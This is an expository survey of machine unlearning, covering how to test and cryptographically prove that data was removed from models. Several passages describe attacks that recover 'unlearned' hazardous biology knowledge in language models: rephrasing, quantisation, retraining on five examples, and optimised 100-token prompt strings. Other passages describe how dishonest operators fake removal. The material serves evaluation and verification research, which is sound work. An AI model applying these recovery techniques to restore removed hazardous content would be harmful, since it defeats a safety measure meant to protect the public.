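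Planted marks can't help someone whose data is already in a model. They also leave a trace only if there is enough marked data. Zhang and colleagues discuss watermarks, which favour certain words throughout a text, and say that testers can detect them when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. One person's posts make up a far smaller share of a web-scale dataset.

#### An operator who wants to pass

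These calculations assume that the operator either removes the data or does nothing. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dishonest operator can defeat the test. The removal request includes the marked pictures, so the operator can briefly train the model to give them their true labels, which breaks the link between the pattern and the owner's label without removing the data. To pass a membership test, the operator can adjust the model's outputs on the requested records to resemble its outputs on records it was never trained on. Both methods take less work than unlearning.

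Xu, Zhu and colleagues propose a test that uses different pictures for the request and the check. The data owner slightly alters a few "trigger" pictures so that training on them makes the model misclassify another picture, which she keeps secret. She later asks for the removal of the triggers and checks whether the model now classifies the secret picture correctly. Cheating is harder because the operator doesn't know which answer to change. But the data owner must still prepare the triggers before training, and planting them means deliberately causing an error in someone else's model.

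### Forgotten content that comes back

With language models, a simple change to the test can reverse a finding of successful unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which rephrasing the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold. It also cites a case where storing the weights with fewer bits, which companies often do to save memory, reversed such a finding without giving the model any new information. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to translated prompts.

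Sometimes a model still gives the content after unlearning, even though its scores on tests of forgetting have changed sharply. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a question about which language an invented author writes in. After unlearning, the probability the model assigned to the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a word-overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's reply still contained the key word, "English".

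Light retraining can also restore what a model seemed to have lost. Feng and colleagues describe a test of the model Zephyr-7B by Jakub Łucki and colleagues. The model originally answered 64.4% of the WMDP questions on hazardous biology correctly. After a popular unlearning method scrambled its internal processing of that subject, its accuracy fell to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Łucki and colleagues then trained it on five retained examples, and its accuracy rose back to 62.4%.

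#### Recovery or new teaching?

If a model answers correctly after retraining, either it kept the knowledge or the retraining taught it. Feng and colleagues argue that many tests can't distinguish these two cases. Their TOFU experiment shows that training on some questions can improve answers to others that the model never learned.

A prompt can also carry information. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold roughly 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that writing down 55% of the answers to the biology test would take about 1,430 bits, so the string could hold them. To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and used seven questions to find a string that worked well on that model. When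 they gave the string to the original model, which had not been trained on the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The result is a warning, but it doesn't show that the string contained the answers. The string may also have helped the model choose better among the options. New learning is an unlikely explanation for the result of Łucki and colleagues' retraining test, since five examples could hardly teach a model the answers to well over a thousand biology questions. Feng and colleagues also take that result as a sign of weak unlearning.

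Test results also depend on the form of the question. With the attack string, an unlearned model chose the letter of the right answer 53.9% of the time, but only 26.3% of its answers were right when it had to write them out. Two evaluators who each used one of these formats could reach opposite conclusions about whether the knowledge was still there.

A fairer test would give the same extra training to a model retrained without the data. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the retrained one, it probably kept some information from the data. But this test again requires a retrained model.

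### Testing the metrics

Dorna and colleagues could make that comparison because they worked with TOFU and a Llama model with only a billion weights. They trained 30 models that knew a set of facts and 30 that didn't, then checked how well 12 common metrics distinguished the two groups. The first column of figures below is the probability that a metric gives a higher score to a model that knows the facts than to one that doesn't.

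The other two columns show whether a clean result still holds after the model is changed, with 1 as the best score. For relearning, Dorna and colleagues trained both the retrained model and the unlearned model on the removed data, then divided the retrained model's improvement by the unlearned model's. If the retrained model's score rises by 20 points and the unlearned model's by 50, the metric gets 0.4, because it had not detected knowledge that made relearning easier.

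| Metric | Tells the models apart | Storage with fewer bits | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of a text the model needs in order to complete it) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio (how the model rates true answers against false ones) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap with the original answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference from the model's error | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

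Extraction strength performed best overall. Membership inference was good at telling the two groups apart, which is unsurprising because these models had trained intensively on a few thousand questions. The results of Hayes and colleagues suggest it would do much worse on ordinary pretraining data. Even in these tests, its clean results often didn't last, and Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

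The experiments also show that a model can forget too much. On a combined forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge of the removed facts, the retrained model got 0.31 and SimNPO, the method that ranked first overall, got 0.32. One method based on gradient ascent got 0.97, but the resulting model is easy to tell from a retrained one and scored almost zero on the privacy tests. Without the retrained model for comparison, an evaluator would have had no reason to prefer 0.32 to 0.97.

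Because the metrics disagree, an operator can also choose which ones to report. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* describes research in which the same model passed one check and failed another, and warns that providers may publish only the favourable results. If each of 12 independent tests had an 80% chance of catching a failed removal, there would still be a 93% chance that at least one missed it. An operator who names the tests before running them and publishes every result gives much better evidence.

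### When the behaviour is what matters

Behavioural tests are the right evidence when the goal is to change behaviour. Ren and colleagues give the example of filtering harmful knowledge, where suppressing the output may be enough. If a company promises that its chatbot won't give out a woman's home address, it can test that promise without a retrained model for comparison, because any answer that contains the address breaks it.

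Testers can also calculate how much a clean result shows. If they send 3,000 prompts chosen at random from ordinary use and the address never appears, they can be 95% confident that it would appear in fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. This limit doesn't apply to prompts designed to extract the address, so the company should also test rephrased questions, translations and known attacks, and repeat the tests on the compressed version that customers will use.

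How thorough the tests need to be depends on what access people have to the model. Feng and colleagues recommend matching tests to how people will use it. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot can't retrain it, so it may not matter whether retraining would recover what was removed. But anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a promise about its behaviour would have to hold even after retraining.

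## How can an outsider check that the removal procedure was carried out?

The proofs for SISA, replay and certified removal all assume that the operator followed the procedure. A dishonest operator can get round many checks by training a second model without the record, showing that one to the auditor, and keeping the old one in service. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, call this forking. To rule it out, along with simpler kinds of cheating, an outsider has to establish four things:

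1. The operator fixed the list of training data before anyone asked for a removal.
2. The agreed training program produced the model from that list and nothing else.
3. The removed record is no longer on the list, and later training doesn't bring it back.
4. The model that answers customers' questions is the one that passed the other checks.

The operator can lock in the list without showing it to anyone by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string that can be computed from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so if the operator later changed the list, its hash would no longer match the published one. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

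The other conditions are about what a computer did, and there are three main ways to check that:

| Route | What the outsider must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor repeats the training steps | The auditor, who sees the data and the weights | About as much computing as the steps being checked |
| A secure chip signs a statement of what it ran | The chip's maker and the program on the chip | Very little memory in the system tested for unlearning |
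| The operator produces a cryptographic proof | The mathematics of the proof and the software that checks it | For fine-tuning a language model, roughly 1,000 times the computing of the step itself |

### Repeating the steps

Weng and colleagues note that an auditor could check a SISA removal by repeating the retraining from the saved checkpoints and the shard's data. This is the simplest method, but the auditor has to allow for rounding differences between chips, and it exposes the component models, which the operator may consider trade secrets.

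Checking only a sample of the steps takes less computing but is a poor way to find a single record. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and uses each record once. An operator hiding one record has to lie about only one step. An auditor who repeats 100 steps chosen at random has a 1% chance of picking that step, and would need to repeat 9,500 for a 95% chance.

Several companies could instead run the same training and compare results. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this requires only one company in the group to be honest. The drawback for removal is that every company in the group needs its own copy of the data.

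### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine can't alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program and its result. Weng and colleagues used Intel's version, SGX, to run SISA:

1. The data owner sends her records, and the enclave program stores a short fingerprint of each one in a compact filter.
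2. During training, the program loads records from ordinary storage and checks each one against the filter. It saves a checkpoint after every slice and signs a statement that links the filter, the training program and the resulting model.
3. To remove a record, the program deletes its fingerprint and the affected checkpoints, retrains as usual in SISA and signs a new statement.
4. When the model is in use, the program signs each prediction together with the hash of the model that made it. A second enclave can monitor these signatures so that the data owner doesn't have to check every prediction herself.

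The checkpoints are too large to keep in the enclave, so an operator could try to put an old one back. To detect this, the program gives each checkpoint a random number, keeps the number inside the enclave, and includes it in the checkpoint's hash, so an old checkpoint fails the hash check.

Weng and colleagues tested the system on one shard of 56,073 shopping records, using a small two-layer network. The extra bookkeeping took about 3 megabytes. The enclave had about 94 megabytes of usable memory, whereas a language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Weng and colleagues suggest moving the heavy computation to graphics chips but say that doing so without losing accuracy or security needs more research.

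The data owner no longer has to trust the operator, but she has to trust Intel and assume that the enclave's programs have no bugs. Weng and colleagues also leave out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker can steal secret keys by observing how a chip behaves as it runs. An attacker who stole the signing key could sign a false statement about any training run.

### Proving the training with cryptography

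A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider check the training calculation without relying on a chip maker. The operator writes the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that they know numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing those numbers, which include the data and the weights. If the claim is false, the operator has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

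*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, by Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, explains why some simpler schemes fail. An operator can't prove removal by handing over the weights and the remaining data, because different data can produce the same weights. Proving only the removal step isn't enough either, because the operator may have lied about how they trained the original model. Even an operator who proves every training and removal step could remove a record in one round and add it back in the next.

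Their protocol therefore keeps two lists, one of training records and one of removed records, and links every update to the one before:

1. The operator starts with both lists empty. They publish hashes of the two lists, the initial model and any other information that training needs, along with a proof that they set up the model as agreed.
2. When new data arrives, the operator trains on it and publishes new hashes. A proof of training shows that they ran the agreed program, that no new record is on the removed list, and that the removed list hasn't changed.
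3. When someone asks for a removal, the operator moves the hash of her record from the training list to the removed list and retrains. A proof of unlearning shows that they did both correctly.
4. The operator sends the data owner evidence that her record is on the removed list. The proofs guarantee that no record is on both lists, so hers can't be in the training data.

The removed list is a **hash chain**. If H is the hash function, c₀ is a fixed starting value, and the operator removes records from Alice, Bob and Carol in that order, then

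c₁ = H(c₀, Alice's record), c₂ = H(c₁, Bob's record), c₃ = H(c₂, Carol's record)

where each record enters as its own hash. The operator publishes c₃. To convince Bob, the operator gives him c₁ and the hash of Carol's record. He adds the hash of his own record, calculates c₂ and then c₃, and compares the result with the published value. Every later removal has to extend the chain from c₃, so the operator can't quietly take Bob off the list and train on his record again.

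An operator who brings a record back can't produce a valid proof for that update, but someone has to keep checking the proofs to notice. Eisenhofer and colleagues say it is enough if a majority of honest users check the updates, or if users trust an auditor to do it. Bob's evidence also gets longer as others join the list after him. If a million removals followed his, he would need about a million hashes, or roughly 32 megabytes.

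#### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the cost on artificial data with 100 records of ten numbers each, going through the data three times. They used a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, and all the models were very small:

| Model | Equations | Time to prove training | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8.1 million | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
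| Logistic regression | 9.0 million | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 21.9 million | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 42.0 million | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Proving that the linear regression was retrained without ten of its 100 records took 4 minutes 58 seconds. Proofs for two approximate methods were faster. Subtracting a record's saved updates took 2 minutes 18 seconds to prove, and gradient ascent took 53 seconds. But a proof shows only that the operator ran the agreed method, so it proves exact removal only if that method is exact. Subtraction generally leaves some of the record's influence in the model, even when the proof is valid.

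The protocol also doesn't check which model the operator uses to answer customers. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave that to separate proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced a particular answer.

### Keeping the dataset fixed

Forging is easier for an operator who controls the random choice of batches. Eisenhofer and colleagues generate the random choices from an agreed seed, so the protection against forging depends heavily on who picks the seed. *zkUnlearner* instead requires publicly verifiable randomness, which the operator can't influence and anyone can check. If one of 256 records is removed and each batch holds ten, an operator who chooses freely can search about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible batches, whereas verifiable randomness leaves only 26 in each pass through the data.

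The scheme also handles removal differently. The operator commits to the dataset once and never changes it. A separate list, called a mask, has a 1 for every record in use and a 0 for every removed one, and the training program multiplies each record's contribution by its bit. For a single weight wⱼ in linear regression, the gradient becomes

(1/N̂) Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢⱼ (prediction for i − yᵢ)

where bᵢ is the bit for record i and N̂ is the number of records still in use. After each request, the operator combines the old mask with the new one so that a bit stays 1 only if it is 1 in both. A record that has once been set to 0 therefore stays out.

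The operator can reuse the same dataset and equations for each removal. A commitment hides the mask too, so other people can't see which records were removed or how many. The mask can also cover part of a record, such as the pixels that show a face.

The tests covered a single training step with a batch of 50 records on an ordinary desktop processor. Proving the step took 0.37 seconds for linear regression and 0.94 seconds for a network with four hidden neurons. Checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes long. The mask added less than 2% to the number of equations. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving one pass through 100,000 records would take about half an hour for the network. The proof system also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates its public parameters from secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge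 proofs.

#### Finding near-duplicates

Verifiable randomness doesn't help if another record has nearly the same effect on the model as the removed one. In that case, the operator must also prove which records in a batch have gradients within a set distance of the removed record's. Proving this took 0.62 seconds for a batch of 50.

It is less clear what to do with a record that the test flags. If Bob's photograph is almost identical to Alice's, removing Bob's would discard data he may want the operator to use. People could also request removals to damage a model. *zkUnlearner* leaves this question open. The test could also flag unrelated records late in training, when most gradients are small and therefore close to one another.

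### How far proofs reach in 2026

Proofs now exist for parts of the training of much larger models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. Such a proof would meet the first two conditions for the fine-tuning data. The table gives proving times for these and other systems. Most of the times come from Xia and colleagues' survey, and Kaizen's comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

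| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A fixed model's score on 512 tokens (main operations only) | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds |
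| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | under 15 minutes |

The times aren't directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and with different security settings. *VeriLoRA* needs another 156 to 554 seconds to generate commitments. Much of the time and memory goes to accounting for every intermediate value in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, one LoRA step used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program processed the layers one at a time.

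Proving the whole training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques, according to Liang and colleagues, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about proofs of full retraining for unlearning. Liang and colleagues therefore have the operator prove how well a finished model predicts text chosen by an auditor. The operator must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the text, so the operator can't adjust the model to suit the test.

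An auditor could use the removed text for this test and get a genuine score. But the proof doesn't show what data the operator trained on, so the score has the same weaknesses as any other membership test. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) also doesn't provide an outside check, because its "auditability" depends on a comparison made by the provider, who holds both the original and the unlearned model.

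#### Checking the model in service

Proofs of inference can meet the fourth condition, and an auditor doesn't need one for every answer. Suppose an operator secretly uses the old model for 5% of answers. If the auditor picks 100 answers at random afterwards and asks for proofs, the chance that none of them came from the old model is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 25 hours on one chip.

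These proofs are getting faster to produce. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single chip. At that speed, proving 100 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 16 minutes.

The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model's weights to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, because floating-point arithmetic is hard to express in the equations they use. If the operator serves the original floating-point version, the proof applies to a slightly different model.

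### Why isolation could make checking cheaper

*zkUnlearner* notes that a SISA operator needs to supply a proof only for the component whose shard contained the record. The estimate below is calculated from published proving times, not measured in an experiment.

Suppose an operator fine-tunes a model with 3 billion weights on 10,000 examples, one at a time, in a single pass. At *VeriLoRA*'s 122 seconds per example, proving the whole run would take about 14 days on one chip, not counting the commitments. If the operator instead trains ten separate adapters on 1,000 examples each, a removal requires a new proof for only one of them, which takes about 34 hours. For the other nine, the outsider checks that each adapter's hash matches the one published before the removal, which takes seconds.

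Some removals need no new proof of training. If an operator removes a data owner's whole collection from a model like FlexOlmo by deleting that owner's expert, an outsider only has to confirm that the remaining parts have the same hashes as before and that the served model no longer includes the expert. The same applies when an operator switches off some of S3T's adapters. Isolation also helps an auditor who repeats the steps, because they need the data and checkpoints for only one component.

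These savings depend on an earlier check that takes more work. A matching hash shows that a component hasn't changed, but not what the operator trained it on. If the operator had secretly used Alice's record in component 3 as well as component 7, component 3 would still have the same hash after a false removal. Someone therefore has to verify the original training of every component, and isolation doesn't reduce the work that takes. The outsider also needs evidence about everything the components share, including the tokenizer, the base model and the rule that assigned records to shards.

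The saving shrinks as requests spread over more shards. Isolation can also make the model in service more work to check. If ten full-sized components vote on an answer, checking it requires ten proofs of inference instead of the one needed for a single model.

### What a valid check doesn't cover

All these checks cover only the data and models the operator has declared. Weng and colleagues explicitly exclude copies of the data or the model, and *zkUnlearner* acknowledges that no such scheme can stop an operator from secretly passing data to someone else. An operator could prove that a record was removed from the declared model and still have it on a backup disk. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention proofs of secure erasure as a possible addition, but describe erasure as a difficult problem in its own right.

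The operator may also have trained other models on the record. A company might use the same customer data for a chatbot, a search tool and a fraud detector, and a proof for the chatbot doesn't cover the other two. It also doesn't cover a smaller model that was trained on the chatbot's answers before the removal. To cover these, the operator would have to declare every model that used the data, and the outsider would have no cryptographic way to tell whether the declaration was complete.

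Even within the declared dataset, a proof that a record was removed doesn't rule out remaining copies or near-copies of it. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the hash of a record includes an identifier for the person who supplied it. If Alice and Bob supplied the same sentence, or nearly the same one, the two records have different hashes, so the proof that Alice's is absent remains valid while Bob's is still in use.

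A more flexible audit could find some of these copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the operator first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a function they choose, such as a count of the training records that share a long passage with the removed text. They would still have to decide how long a passage should count.

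These protocols work best for people who knowingly gave their data to the operator and kept a record of it. A woman whose web page ended up in a bulk collection has no such record. The operator may have removed the headings or split the page into pieces before training, and then the hash of her own copy would match nothing on the training list. She would have to learn how the operator stored her text before she could ask for proof that it was gone.

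*Towards Reliable Forgetting* reports that dishonest providers can exploit weaknesses in existing verification methods to keep data while appearing to have removed it.
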